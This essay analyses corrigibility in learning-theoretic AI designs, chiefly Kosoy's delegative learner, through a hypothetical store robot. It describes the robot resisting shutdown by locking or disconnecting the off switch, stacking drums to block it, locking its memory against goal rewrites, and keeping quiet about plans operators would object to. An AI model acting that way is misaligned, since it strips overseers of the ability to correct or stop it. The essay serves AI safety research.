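This protection fails once the robot has only the closure hypothesis left, even though hardly anyone would lock the cabinet on the way to the switch. The theorem requires the operator to be sane under every hypothesis. Under the closure hypothesis, pressing the switch leads into a trap and locking the cabinet prevents that, so a sane operator asked to choose the robot's move would lock the cabinet every time. The robot can infer this from the hypothesis, so it locks the cabinet without asking.

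The model allows such an operator because it treats pressing the switch as an event in the environment, while the advisor's policy covers only what the operator would do if choosing the robot's action. The definitions don't require the two to agree, so the same person could be on the way to press the switch and still lock it away if asked to choose for the robot.

Sanity would also have required disconnecting the switch before that day, if possible. Suppose the operator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of pressing the switch each day, and the robot can disconnect it permanently. Under the closure hypothesis, the long-run value is 0.6 if the robot disconnects the switch today and 0.5994 if it waits until tomorrow. The difference is small, but it doesn't vanish as the horizon grows, so by this standard an operator who leaves the switch connected for even one day is not sane.

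Making the shutdown temporary does not stop the robot from locking the cabinet. Suppose the operator always restarts the robot after a week, and no orders go out in the meantime. An idle week is not a trap, because the loss disappears over a long horizon, so a sane operator may let the press go through. But locking the cabinet is still the optimal action because it saves a week's orders. A sane operator must therefore lock it sometimes, which is enough for the robot to lock it every time.

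A designer can make the robot accept the switch and still keep the theorem by adding a "fault hypothesis" about what a press means. Under this hypothesis, the operator usually reaches for the switch because something has gone wrong, carrying on would do more damage than an idle week, and the operator would never lock the cabinet. On ordinary days it makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that a press merely leaves the robot idle for a week, so the robot's daily work never eliminates it. When the operator walks to the cabinet, the robot either leaves the cabinet alone or delegates, depending on which hypothesis it drew last. The operator can press the switch in both cases.

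Routine tests of the switch would gradually remove this protection, because the robot would learn from them that it can safely ignore what a press might mean. Suppose both hypotheses start at 50%, and that one press in five is a harmless test under the fault hypothesis, while every press is harmless under the other. After one harmless test, the probability of the fault hypothesis is 17% or 18%, depending on whether the robot delegated. After two, it is 4% or 5%, so the robot discards the hypothesis and locks the cabinet the next time the operator reaches for the switch.

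A robot that has stopped asking about shutdown on ordinary days may still ask the first time it sees smoke, just as it might ask about a frozen pipe in the first hard frost. But this works only for circumstances the robot can observe. If the operator sees something odd on a camera the robot can't access, the robot's state is the same as on any other day, and it has no reason to ask until the operator moves towards the switch.

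### Staying within the operator's repertoire

Real operators do not lock the cabinet when they want to use the switch. Suppose every hypothesis on the robot's list says that the operator would never do so, and suppose that closure is true. The operator is then not sane, so the theorem does not apply. The algorithm does not cover this case either, because it needs an optimal plan made up of actions the operator would take, and the only optimal action here is to lock the cabinet.

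The designer has to fill the gap. The simplest way is to have the robot follow the best plan that uses only actions the operator would take. That robot leaves the cabinet open and lets the operator switch it off, even though it expects no reward afterwards and could have prevented the shutdown.

This does restrain the robot, and it has one clear advantage over delegation. The robot eventually stops making requests as it learns, but this restraint gets stronger, because it is strongest when the robot is certain that the operator would never lock the cabinet. However, the guarantee on regret no longer holds. By Kosoy's measure, a robot that lets the operator switch it off early on has a regret of about 0.6, the same as if it had flooded the building.

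A different measure of performance might remove the conflict. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes a learner that deals with traps by starting with actions it knows to be safe and gradually discovering others. The guarantee would compare the learner with the best policy that uses only discoverable safe actions. If locking the cabinet never counts as one of these, leaving it open would not count against the robot. Kosoy does not apply the idea to off switches, and somebody would have to decide what makes an action safe.

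The robot avoids disconnecting the switch because it limits itself to actions the operator might take, not because it accepts the operator's authority. This difference can affect its behavior in ordinary situations. Suppose the operator disconnects the switch one morning in ten to clean the cabinet, and the robot's description of its state doesn't include whether cleaning is due. The robot may then disconnect the switch every morning, because the operator sometimes does so and, under the closure hypothesis, the robot does better by doing it more often.

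The robot might also obstruct the operator through a series of harmless moves. On busy days the operator stacks drums in the corridor that leads to the cabinet, so the robot may do so too, and enough drums will make the switch unreachable. The check covers only one action in one state at a time. This would be enough with a sane operator, since no single step could lead into a trap. But when an operator stacks drums for convenience, there is no assurance that the stacking won't lead into one.

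The brake also gives the robot no reason to help keep the switch working. If the switch breaks, a corrigible agent, as Soares and colleagues define it, would tend to repair it or at least tell somebody. The store robot could repair it too, if the operator might do so. But under the closure hypothesis the robot gets no reward for a working switch, so it fills orders instead.

### A gadget the advisor does not recognize

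The drums in the corridor illustrate on a small scale an objection that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put to Kosoy in 2019. Shah imagined an AI that has learned to maximize paperclips and has built a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn atoms into paperclips without further help. The advisor does not realize what the nanorobot will do. Shah did not see how delegation would prevent the disaster. An advisor who can't recognize the danger may well approve the action that sets it off.

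Kosoy replied that the AI would not get that far, because the advisor does not do complicated things without understanding them, and an AI that keeps to the advisor's repertoire can't either. To keep this from being too restrictive, Kosoy proposed a shared diary in which the advisor writes down the reasoning behind any complicated plan before acting on it. The AI must then do the same, giving an explanation that the advisor could have written and would find convincing.

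This answer is stronger than a promise that somebody will inspect the gadget, because it checks the steps that lead to the gadget rather than the finished object. An operator who would never assemble an unexplained machine also rules out assembling one. The diary would also make some of the obstruction in the store harder. An operator might write "disconnecting the switch to clean the cabinet", but probably not on a morning when the cabinet is clean. If the environment includes the cleaning record, the robot can no longer treat all mornings alike.

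Kosoy acknowledged that the diary is not a sufficient defence against manipulation. The AI could write only entries that the advisor might have written and still mislead, by including every such argument for its plan and none against it. Kosoy hoped to strengthen the proposal with ideas from debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Shah thought this sounded good.

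Shah also asked whether delegation offers any safety beyond having a human review all of the AI's actions, or whether it just achieves the same review with less human effort. Kosoy answered that the current version more or less does the latter, though the review would be conservative. Kosoy expected a later version to replace the division into permitted and forbidden actions with a limit on how far the AI's policy may differ from the advisor's, so that the AI would act as the advisor does at their best.

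An operator who reviewed every action would see the robot's plan to lock the cabinet and could forbid it. The delegative learner replaces most of that review with its own prediction of what the operator would do. This saves the operator time and leads to the same result when the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the operator finds out only after the robot has locked the cabinet.

Shah doubted the focus on traps more generally, because a capable AI seems unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident. Shah worried more about an AI that causes one deliberately, while working against people. Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes can also be seen as results of ignorance. For instance, an AI that tampers with its reward signal may not know that the signal no longer reflects what its designers intended. This reply does not fit the locked cabinet very well, because under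 the closure hypothesis the robot may be right about everything in its model, including that the store will close without it. It locks the cabinet because it understands the situation, so advice about the store would not change its decision.

### An advisor who can follow what is going on

In an earlier discussion with Kosoy, AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor asked why one should expect an advisor to avoid every catastrophic action and sometimes find an optimal one. To judge an action, Taylor argued, the advisor would have to understand a good deal about the AI's own decisions, including its models of the world. Taylor gave the example of an AI in the middle of a plan to build a nuclear reactor, with an advisor who doesn't know how reactors work.

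A person who is sane when working alone may not be when taking over someone else's half-finished work. Kosoy accepted this as a problem. Even if an AI behaves exactly as the advisor would have, its reasons are hidden, so the advisor can't take over and continue the same plan. The diary was Kosoy's answer here too. An advisor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of reactors, so the AI would have to supply one before it could start building. Taylor remarked that this is essentially the same as making the AI transparent. Kosoy partly agreed, but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the learning process rather than from a separate technique.

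Taylor's doubt applies especially to shutdown. Suppose the store robot is halfway through a reaction that needs constant cooling, and the operator doesn't know this. The operator may have good reasons to shut the robot down and still cause an explosion. In the model, a sane operator never makes such a choice, so the robot treats every choice as informed. It could conclude that the operator was confused only if it had a hypothesis that allowed for confused operators, and the theorem excludes such hypotheses if the confusion could be fatal.

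The diary would help if the operator read it in time. But Kosoy's version depends on further assumptions, including that writing in the diary has no side effects on the rest of the world. Kosoy also thought the idea deserved a formal analysis that treats the advisor as a second learning agent. Until someone does that analysis, it is hard to know how much of Taylor's objection the diary addresses.

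### Reaching the advisor, and what a request gives away

In the 2018 account of the research programme, Kosoy also pointed out that delegation in its current form requires an advisor who is ready to act in the agent's place at any moment, which is unrealistic if the agent acts quickly. The advisor could instead take over for longer intervals, with everything done in an interval treated as a single action, but Kosoy notes that the regret bound would then suffer an exponential penalty.

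The penalty can be very large. Suppose the robot has ten actions, the operator picks the best one with a probability of just over 0.1, and an interval lasts 20 rounds. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions, and the operator has about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of picking the best one. The term 1/*ε* + *A* in Kosoy's bound grows from 20 to about 2 × 10²⁰. To get the same guarantee, the robot would need a horizon 10¹⁹ times as long, counted in intervals.

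The operator's availability also matters during a shutdown. In the model, the operator answers every request in the same round, but a real operator walking towards the cabinet may not notice that the robot has just asked what to do. If the robot waits for an answer, the operator can switch it off as intended. If its designer has given it a default action for unanswered requests, such as carrying on with the plan, it locks the cabinet. The theorem doesn't cover the choice between waiting and taking a default action, because no request goes unanswered in the model.

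The other difficulty Kosoy raises is that the theory ignores the side effects of delegation. At the very least, advisors remember what they did. The only exception Kosoy could think of was an agent and an advisor both running as programs inside an encrypted computation. Kosoy expected less complete models of the environment, which leave such effects unspecified, to solve the problem.

If the operator has an off switch, asking could have large side effects. A robot that asks whether to lock the cabinet reveals that it was considering this, and many operators would switch it off immediately. Kosoy's learner asks anyway, because it follows a fixed rule and its model doesn't include this effect. A learner that predicted the operator's reaction and decided whether to ask by weighing the expected reward would have a good reason not to mention the plans the operator would most want to hear about.

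## Changing a delegative learner's goals

Besides switching the robot off, the operator may want to give it a new goal. Kosoy's 2019 algorithm doesn't cover this because its reward function is fixed. In a 2018 plan for the wider research programme, Kosoy wrote that the dangers of self-modification can naturally be treated as traps, because an agent may be unable to undo a change to itself. Kosoy added that any modification that changes the utility function can be treated as a trap too.

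### Self-modification as a trap

Both remarks concern an agent that improves its own software and might damage itself by mistake. Suppose the store robot has written a faster route planner. Under Kosoy's proposal, the robot doesn't install the planner on its own, at least initially. It suggests the change and delegates the decision to the operator, who approves only if the robot explains in ordinary language why the change is safe and worth making. As with the diary, the robot must choose an explanation that the operator might have written. Kosoy expects this to keep the robot honest, though the robot could still give only the arguments in favour.

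These requests would run out like any others. After enough approvals, the robot would install new planners on its own.

Kosoy also suggests analysing self-modification as a game whose players are all the possible versions of the agent. Whichever version is running makes the moves. If the versions had different goals, each would have to guard against the others. Kosoy thinks it may be possible to assume that the versions cooperate perfectly, because a change of utility function counts as a trap, and a good player avoids traps.

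This rule protects the robot's goal from the robot's own programming errors, but it doesn't distinguish between those errors and deliberate changes by the operator. Replacing "fill orders" with "avoid spills" makes the robot fill fewer orders, whether the robot does it by accident or the operator does it on purpose, so both changes are equally bad by the current goal. Under the rule, modified successors also keep the present goal, along with any reason it provides for resisting correction.

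### What a rewrite costs

In the 2018 plan, Kosoy treats a rewrite of the agent's source code like the agent's death. Both put the agent in a state it can't leave, and the value of that state depends on how the world goes on without the agent. After a rewrite, the machine still drives around the store, but it counts as part of that world because the old agent is gone.

On this valuation, rewriting the learner's goal is a trap only if it leaves the world worse by the standard of the old goal. It usually will, because there may no longer be anyone pursuing that goal.

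Suppose the store fills 80% of its orders with the robot as it is, and would fill 30% if the operator permanently rewrote the robot to avoid spills. The robot expects a reward of 0.8 per round under its current goal if it is left alone, and 0.3 if it is rewritten. The rewrite is therefore a trap that a sane operator would never choose, and a confident robot that can lock its own memory has a reason to do so. Telling the robot that the operator now cares more about spills doesn't change either expected reward.

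Evidence about the store could change them. Suppose the robot also considers a leak hypothesis, under which careless handling is slowly ruining the store. If there is a leak, the store will fill only 10% of its orders if the robot is left alone, but still 30% after the rewrite. An agent that simply maximized expected reward and gave the leak a probability of *q* would expect 0.8 − 0.7*q* if left alone. It would accept the rewrite only if *q* were above 5/7, or about 71%. If *q* started at 20%, the agent would need evidence more than ten times as likely with a leak as without one.

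The delegative learner needs much less evidence. Suppose it has only one chance to accept or block the rewrite. A sane operator would never block the rewrite if there is a leak, and would never allow it if there isn't. As long as neither possibility has fallen below the learner's threshold for discarding hypotheses, the learner delegates the decision to the operator. With a threshold of 10%, a 10% probability of a leak is enough.

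However, the reason for the change must relate to orders. An operator who wants fewer spills because they smell bad is not sane in Kosoy's sense, since the rewrite loses orders and gains none. If the robot asks and this operator allows the rewrite, the robot concludes that there must be a leak. The correction succeeds only because the robot misunderstands the operator's reason, and would have failed if the robot had already ruled out a leak.

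### Learning the goal from the advisor

This robot knows its reward function from the start, but the agent in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy's 2017 forerunner of DRL, has to learn it. Each hypothesis describes both an environment and a reward function, and only the advisor knows which hypothesis is true. Kosoy notes that the setting is a special case of an assistance game, in which a machine serves a person whose goal it doesn't know.

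The advisor must favour the best action, and the probability of a worse action must fall exponentially with the long-run value it would lose. Suppose the horizon is a million rounds, and the advisor is 37% as likely to take an action that wastes one round's reward as to take the best action. Flooding the building on the first day wastes nearly a million rounds' reward, so its probability relative to the best action is about *e* to the power of −1,000,000. This is never exactly zero, and Kosoy acknowledged to a reader that such an advisor might fall into a trap. But the advisor becomes more careful as the horizon grows, because a trap then loses more reward.

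The robot calculates how much value each action would lose, on average across its hypotheses, compared with the best action under each hypothesis. It delegates if every action would lose more than a certain threshold. A reader explains in a comment on the post how to set this threshold. For the million-round horizon, it is about a hundredth of one round's reward, so the robot loses at most about 10,000 rounds' reward in total by acting alone. It also delegates up to about 10,000 times, losing about one round's reward each time because the operator is imperfect. The total loss, ignoring constants, is about 2% of what the robot could have earned. Lowering the threshold would lead to fewer mistakes but more delegation.

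Kosoy proves that the agent's share of the attainable value approaches 100% as the horizon grows, whichever hypothesis on its list is true. An operator who has only beliefs about the environment can also serve as the advisor. If those beliefs are well calibrated, the agent eventually does about as well as anyone could with the operator's information.

In this setting, a correction can change what the robot takes its goal to be. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the operator wants more orders filled or fewer spills, and gives each goal a probability of 50%. A fast pour fills more orders and a slow pour spills less. The operator chooses the pour that suits their goal four times out of five, so each choice changes the odds by a factor of four. The wrong pour loses a full round's reward, and the robot asks the operator whenever it expects to lose more than 2% of that reward.

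After two fast pours, the probability that the operator wants fewer spills is 6%, so the robot asks again. Two slow pours then return the probability to 50%, and two more raise it to 94%. The robot doesn't resist these corrections, because it learns from them which goal it should have been pursuing all along.

If the third choice is also a fast pour, the probability falls to 1.5% and the robot stops asking. An operator who wants fewer spills has a 1 in 65 chance of leaving the robot with the wrong goal this way. The operator can no longer correct the mistake by choosing a pour, because the robot observes the advisor's choices only when it delegates. Rewriting the code would still work, but a robot that includes rewrites in its model would now count the rewrite as a loss of orders, as the robot that knew its reward from the start did.

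A genuine change in the operator's goal is harder to accommodate. The theorem assumes one true reward function throughout, so the robot treats this year's slow pours and last year's fast ones as evidence about the same goal. Kosoy's definition allows rewards to depend on the whole history, so a designer could include the hypothesis "fill orders until the operator announces a change, then avoid spills". A robot that believed this would start avoiding spills after the announcement. But if it expected to earn less reward afterwards, it would have a reason to prevent the announcement.

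### Corrupt states

The advisor's choices are useful evidence only while they reflect what the advisor wants. Kosoy's examples of corruption include sabotaging the channel between the operator and the AI, manipulating the operator, and replacing the operator with somebody else. In a corrupt state, a learner that simply trusted its advisor would learn the wrong goal.

Kosoy's 2017 solution requires an advisor who is extremely averse to corruption. Until the advisor is corrupted, it must behave as if the agent would do as badly as possible after the corruption. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong, because by the time the corruption happens, the agent may have learned enough to notice it and carry on without advice.

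The definition covers events that an agent can avoid for a long time while keeping most of the attainable value, which includes more than the corruption it was meant to pick out. A reader pointed out that "getting hit in the face with a brick before round 3" also qualifies, even if the agent's actual policy guarantees the hit. The definition is informative only about failures that cause a lasting loss of value.

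In November 2017 Kosoy published a simpler version, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*. In its main example, the advisor may behave arbitrarily in corrupt states, but the agent can reach those states only through an action the advisor would never take. This version also allows partial corruption, in which the advisor becomes less reliable but not useless.

DRL treats corrupt states as dead ends with zero reward, so the robot has nothing to gain from corrupting the operator. For example, if it sent false reports that made the operator approve of everything, that approval would earn the robot no reward. An uncorrupted operator would never send such reports, so the robot doesn't send them either, as long as it keeps the hypothesis that the reports corrupt the operator.

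Kosoy defended this approach to Shah with the example of a person whose brain has been scrambled so that they give high rewards. Shah agreed that an AI should not explore such a state, but thought the main difficulty was giving the AI the right hypotheses. Kosoy replied that any AI capable enough to matter must model people anyway, so modelling the advisor adds little difficulty. That may be true of predicting what operators do, but the hypotheses must also specify which states are corrupt. An AI can predict an operator perfectly without knowing whether someone has manipulated them.

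### A correction or a captured advisor

Suppose the operator has asked for fast pours for two years, and then someone using the operator's account starts to install the spill-avoiding goal. The robot can't tell from the keystrokes whether the operator has changed their mind or a competitor has bribed them or stolen their password.

The revised formalism gives a robot one way to tell whether its operator, who serves as its advisor, has been corrupted. If the advisor can be corrupted only by actions that the advisor would never take, a robot can check its own record and, if it has taken no such action, conclude that the advisor is sound. But a competitor can steal a password without the robot's help, and the formalism's main example excludes such cases by assumption.

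A robot that allows for outside interference has to judge how likely it is that an attempt to rewrite its goal comes from a captured operator. Kosoy does not work through this case, but by Bayes' rule the answer depends on how often the robot expects an uncaptured operator to attempt the rewrite. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has captured the operator, and that a captured operator would attempt the rewrite half the time. If the robot is so sure of its goal that it expects an uncaptured operator to attempt the rewrite only once in 100,000 cases, the attempt raises the probability of capture to 98%. If it expects uncaptured operators to change their minds once in 100 cases, the probability of capture is only about 5%.

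The more certain the robot is that its goal is right, the more a correction looks to it like an attack. In the extreme case, Kosoy's sanity condition, the advisor never chooses a trap. If the robot lets the operator decide and the operator chooses a permanent rewrite of its goal that seems harmful, the robot can explain the choice only by capture or by a hypothesis under which the rewrite helps.

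The designer can make the robot more receptive by raising the probability it assigns to an honest change of mind, but this also makes it more likely to accept a competitor's rewrite. If that probability is 1 in 100, the robot judges a competitor's rewrite to be about 95% likely to be honest. Better evidence, such as a second person's signature or a waiting period, would reduce the conflict. The robot would then need to know which procedures make a correction legitimate, and it can't work that out from its estimate of the correct goal.

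### Judging the future by the current reward function

One alternative is to design the agent to be indifferent to changes in its goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares several designs in a small grid world with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two other squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

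| Agent | How it evaluates a plan | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | By the rewards it will actually receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything |
| Considers later changes | By its current reward function, knowing that a new one would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Ignores later changes | By its current reward function, as if it would always follow that function | Does not avoid the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |

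The agent that considers later changes is the "realistic" planner that Everitt and colleagues described in 2016. In the grid world, it protects a goal that its user wants to correct.

The store robot shows why ignoring changes helps. A robot that considers the rewrite expects 0.8 without it and 0.3 with it, so it resists. A robot that ignores the rewrite expects 0.8 either way, so it gains nothing by locking its memory and won't do so if that takes any effort. But it won't make an effort to stay correctable either, and will stack drums in front of its update port if that saves a minute.

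This lack of interest depends on two assumptions. The reward function must be private, meaning that its contents affect only the agent's own choices, and rewards must depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is installed. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that might violate privacy by changing its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. For agents that consider changes to the reward function, they also assume that the function reveals nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, such an agent might change it just to learn from the user's reaction.

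They do not recommend one design for every purpose, because an agent that considers changes to its reward function protects it from accidents, while an agent that ignores them lets the user change it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a similar benefit in an agent designed to be corrigible, which has an incentive to block physical processes that would corrupt its reward function. Designers may also get one type unintentionally. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two common learning algorithms, suggesting that some variants of SARSA naturally consider changes, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

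Kosoy's learner could either consider goal changes or ignore them, depending on its hypotheses. If they include the rewrite as a state worth 0.3, the learner considers the change and may resist it. If they leave the rewrite out, it behaves like an agent that ignores changes, but the theorem no longer applies because none of its hypotheses is true. Such a robot loses 0.5 in every round after the rewrite, as measured by the old goal.

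Everitt and colleagues also examine agents that learn the intended reward from data the user provides, as in delegative inverse reinforcement learning. Under similar assumptions, these agents have no incentive to distort the data, only to make it more informative. This supports Kosoy's approach during learning, but an agent that is already confident about the reward gains little from more information.

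*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites this research to support a broader claim, that an agent has a "formally derived" incentive to modify any human enforcement that stands between it and its goal. The diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use to analyse incentives can't establish this, because they can only show that an incentive is absent. Some agents do have such an incentive, as the grid world shows, but the agent that ignores changes does not.

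### Serving the user's values instead

Kosoy's programme now aims for AI that learns and serves the user's values, rather than for corrigibility. In the 2023 overview, Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it approximately maximizes the user's utility function, as judged by the user's own beliefs. The main proposal, superimitation, is for an AI that infers what a person is trying to achieve and pursues the same ends more effectively. Kosoy still calls superimitation one candidate among possible approaches in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL).

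The AI would infer the user's values only from the user's life before the AI began to influence them, so it would have no incentive to make the user easier to satisfy. A later change of mind would count only if the user's earlier values allow for it. If the store's operator, on the first morning, wanted orders filled but would also have wanted their future judgement respected, the AI should switch to avoiding spills when they ask. But if the AI has misread those first-morning values, the operator has no separate right to overrule it.

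Kosoy thinks one weak form of corrigibility, the "Hippocratic principle" from 2021, may be feasible. Under this principle, an AI should not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than if the user handled them alone. An AI could satisfy this principle and still refuse a change of goal, as long as the user thinks an AI that refuses is better than none.

If people can't easily correct a system later, they have to get more of it right beforehand. One critic hoped that Kosoy and a colleague would not decide by themselves that they had solved alignment and start building. CORAL replied that it would build a superintelligence on these lines only after developing the theory much further and testing its assumptions on scaled-down models. Even then, it would do so only if it could not wait for stronger evidence because other projects were about to build unaligned systems and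 refused to pause. CORAL supports a global moratorium that would also bind CORAL, but it doesn't promise to wait for academic consensus.

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes admired Kosoy's approach but had doubts about it in a 2021 review. In his off-switch example, a designer proves that the AI will score well on its objective, notes that seizing the switch would score badly, and concludes that the AI won't seize it. This seemed too easy to Byrnes, as if corrigibility had been "magically pulled out of a hat". Kosoy answered with an analogy to cryptography, where a proof can rule out every possible attack without listing them, provided its assumptions hold.

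The analogy is fair, but a cryptographic proof guarantees only the property it defines. A regret bound limits the loss of reward, and by the store robot's reward, keeping 0.8 is better than accepting 0.3. If the reward is the user's true utility function, the argument Byrnes describes works whenever seizing the switch would be bad for the user. But the user most needs the switch when the AI has learned that function wrongly, and the argument fails in that case.

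Another reader described Kosoy's method as assuming that humans have many convenient properties, then dropping those assumptions one at a time. Kosoy agreed, and successive versions of the theory have lowered the standard the advisor has to meet. But this progress doesn't address how much authority the advisor has over a confident agent.

Byrnes also worried about how an AI comes to understand the world well enough to form good hypotheses. Byrnes suspected that inventing useful concepts requires a system that is rewarded for productive thoughts and plans how to have more of them. Such a system could have reason to seize its off switch just to keep learning. Kosoy agreed that a theory must cover this kind of thinking and was already trying to formalize it, but did not think the problem invalidated the approach.

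## Newer algorithms that ask a mentor for help

Kosoy's learner makes a limited number of requests and then acts alone. Other researchers have designed learners that rest on quite different assumptions but also ask for help less and less often. These researchers call the advisor a mentor and treat the learner's growing independence as part of the aim.

### Why explorers need a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show what can happen to a learner without a mentor. They consider agents that can't rule out any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every one of these environments, it eventually does as well as anyone could from its current position. This standard is low because it doesn't count past damage that can't be undone. For example, a robot that has flooded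 a building meets it if nobody could do better from that point on.

Even this standard forces an agent to try everything. Suppose the store robot has pulled a lever nine times without benefit and decides never to pull it again. In some possible environment that has looked exactly the same so far, the tenth pull brings the maximum reward forever. The robot would miss that reward for good, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It therefore has to pull the lever a tenth time and, by the same argument, an eleventh. Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent will carry out every computable plan infinitely often in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

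If one of those plans has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 attempts, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can escape only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that it no longer keeps returning to situations where it has a fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent can nearly always find a way to harm itself in the real world. So the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

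The proof assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that earns close to the maximum reward forever. The asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything whether or not the environment contains a heaven.

The theorem covers every event, not only destruction, so the robot permanently disabling its off switch must also either happen or become inaccessible. An agent that explores this thoroughly may disable the switch even if it has no motive to resist shutdown.

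Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor. An agent that avoids potentially fatal risks needs information from somebody else, just as a child can't safely test whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. The mentor doesn't have to recognize every danger, since it may avoid a fatal series of actions just because they are complicated and unfamiliar.

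The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. It has only a finite amount to learn, so this probability falls to zero, and in the long run Mentee earns at least as much as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a small grid world with traps, using a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of its steps and did better than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. The safety guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee may still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief.

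### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A mentor is not enough to keep a learner safe if the learner has too much to ask about. Suppose the robot handles a million deliveries of 10,000 kinds, and the right way to handle one kind reveals nothing about the others. It may ask only 1,000 questions, so it has to guess on at least 90% of the deliveries, and half of its guesses are wrong. If each wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of flooding the building, the robot has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of finishing without a flood, even though the operator would never have caused one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a construction like this to prove that, in general, a learner must either ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe.

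The same paper gives an algorithm that avoids this result when the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. But the paper leaves open whether such an algorithm can also earn a high reward when its actions permanently change its situation. Plaut and colleagues prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (latest version 2026) that it can.

In their setting, the robot works through a single run of *T* rounds without resets. Its situation in each round is described by *n* measurements, such as temperature and pressure. The robot never sees its reward and uses only the operator's answers as feedback. When the robot asks, the operator shows what they would do in that situation. The operator has to follow a fixed rule, but the rule need not be good, because Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the operator's performance instead of the best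 possible policy's.

The robot must know a class of rules that includes the operator's. The class can be infinite, but it has to be simple enough to learn in ordinary prediction problems, where mistakes are harmless.

The other main assumption, local generalization, lets the robot transfer knowledge between similar situations. Suppose the operator chose an action in one situation, and the robot repeats it in another at a distance *d*. Under this assumption, the probability of any outcome differs by at most *λ* × *d* from what it would be if the operator chose the action there, where *λ* is a fixed number. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot, which probably indicate a similar risk of cancer.

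In each round, the robot follows these steps.

1. It predicts what the operator would do, giving more weight to rules that have matched the operator's past answers.

2. It searches its records for a similar situation in which the operator took the predicted action. If there is none within a distance *ε*, it asks, takes the operator's action and adds the case to its records.

3. If there is one, it takes the predicted action.

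4. With a small fixed probability, it also asks what the operator would do as a random check, and reduces the weight of every rule that gave the wrong answer. In a familiar situation it still takes its own predicted action, so a random check is a question without delegation.

The random checks limit how often the robot's predictions are wrong, and the search for similar cases limits the harm a wrong prediction can do. Suppose a run lasts a million rounds, with one measurement on a scale from 0 to 1, *λ* set to 1, and the other constants ignored. The robot makes about 32 wrong predictions, and each adds at most 0.001 to the probability of a bad outcome, for a total of at most about 3%. A fatal mistake can wipe out all the remaining reward, so the robot's regret is at most about 3% of what it could earn in the run.

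### How quickly the questions fade

By the theorem, regret and the expected number of questions both grow more slowly than *T*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). The share of rounds in which the robot asks therefore falls towards zero as runs get longer, but very slowly if there are many measurements.

| Measurements | Share of rounds with a question, *T* = 10⁶ | Share of rounds with a question, *T* = 10¹² |
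|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

With ten measurements, the robot would need a run of 10⁴⁴ rounds to bring the share down to 1%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

Deference therefore fades in Plaut and colleagues' robot as well as in DRL, although the robot, unlike Kosoy's learner, never stops asking altogether. In the example with one measurement, it makes about 1,000 requests per action because a situation is unfamiliar, and these become rarer as its records fill up. It also makes about 32,000 random checks, which continue at the same rate until the last round. The operator therefore keeps receiving questions, but the answers to most of them do not decide the robot's next move.

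The two designs also need different knowledge. Kosoy's needs a finite list of exact hypotheses, while the newer algorithm depends heavily on its measure of similarity between situations. A pipe half a degree above freezing and one half a degree below have similar temperatures, but opening the valve may be safe for the first and burst the second. A suitable measure would therefore put them far apart. The robot only needs to be able to look up these distances, but Plaut and colleagues compare that ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

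### An imitator and its off switch

The model has no external switch, no way to change the agent's goal and no successors. The algorithm still determines what the robot would do about a switch if it could measure the switch and the operator's movements.

The first time the operator walks towards the switch cabinet, the situation is unfamiliar, so the robot asks for help. The operator leaves the cabinet open, and the robot records this. The next time, the robot probably predicts that the operator would leave the cabinet open, and does the same without asking. If it wrongly predicts that the operator would lock the cabinet, it finds no record of the operator doing so in a similar situation and asks again. It can lock the cabinet without asking only if the operator once locked it in a similar situation.

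The robot imitates the operator rather than working out what it would lose by being off, so becoming confident gives it no reason to resist. But suppose the operator locks the cabinet every evening before going home. If the similarity measure doesn't distinguish an operator coming to lock up from one coming to press the switch, the robot may lock the cabinet at the wrong moment.

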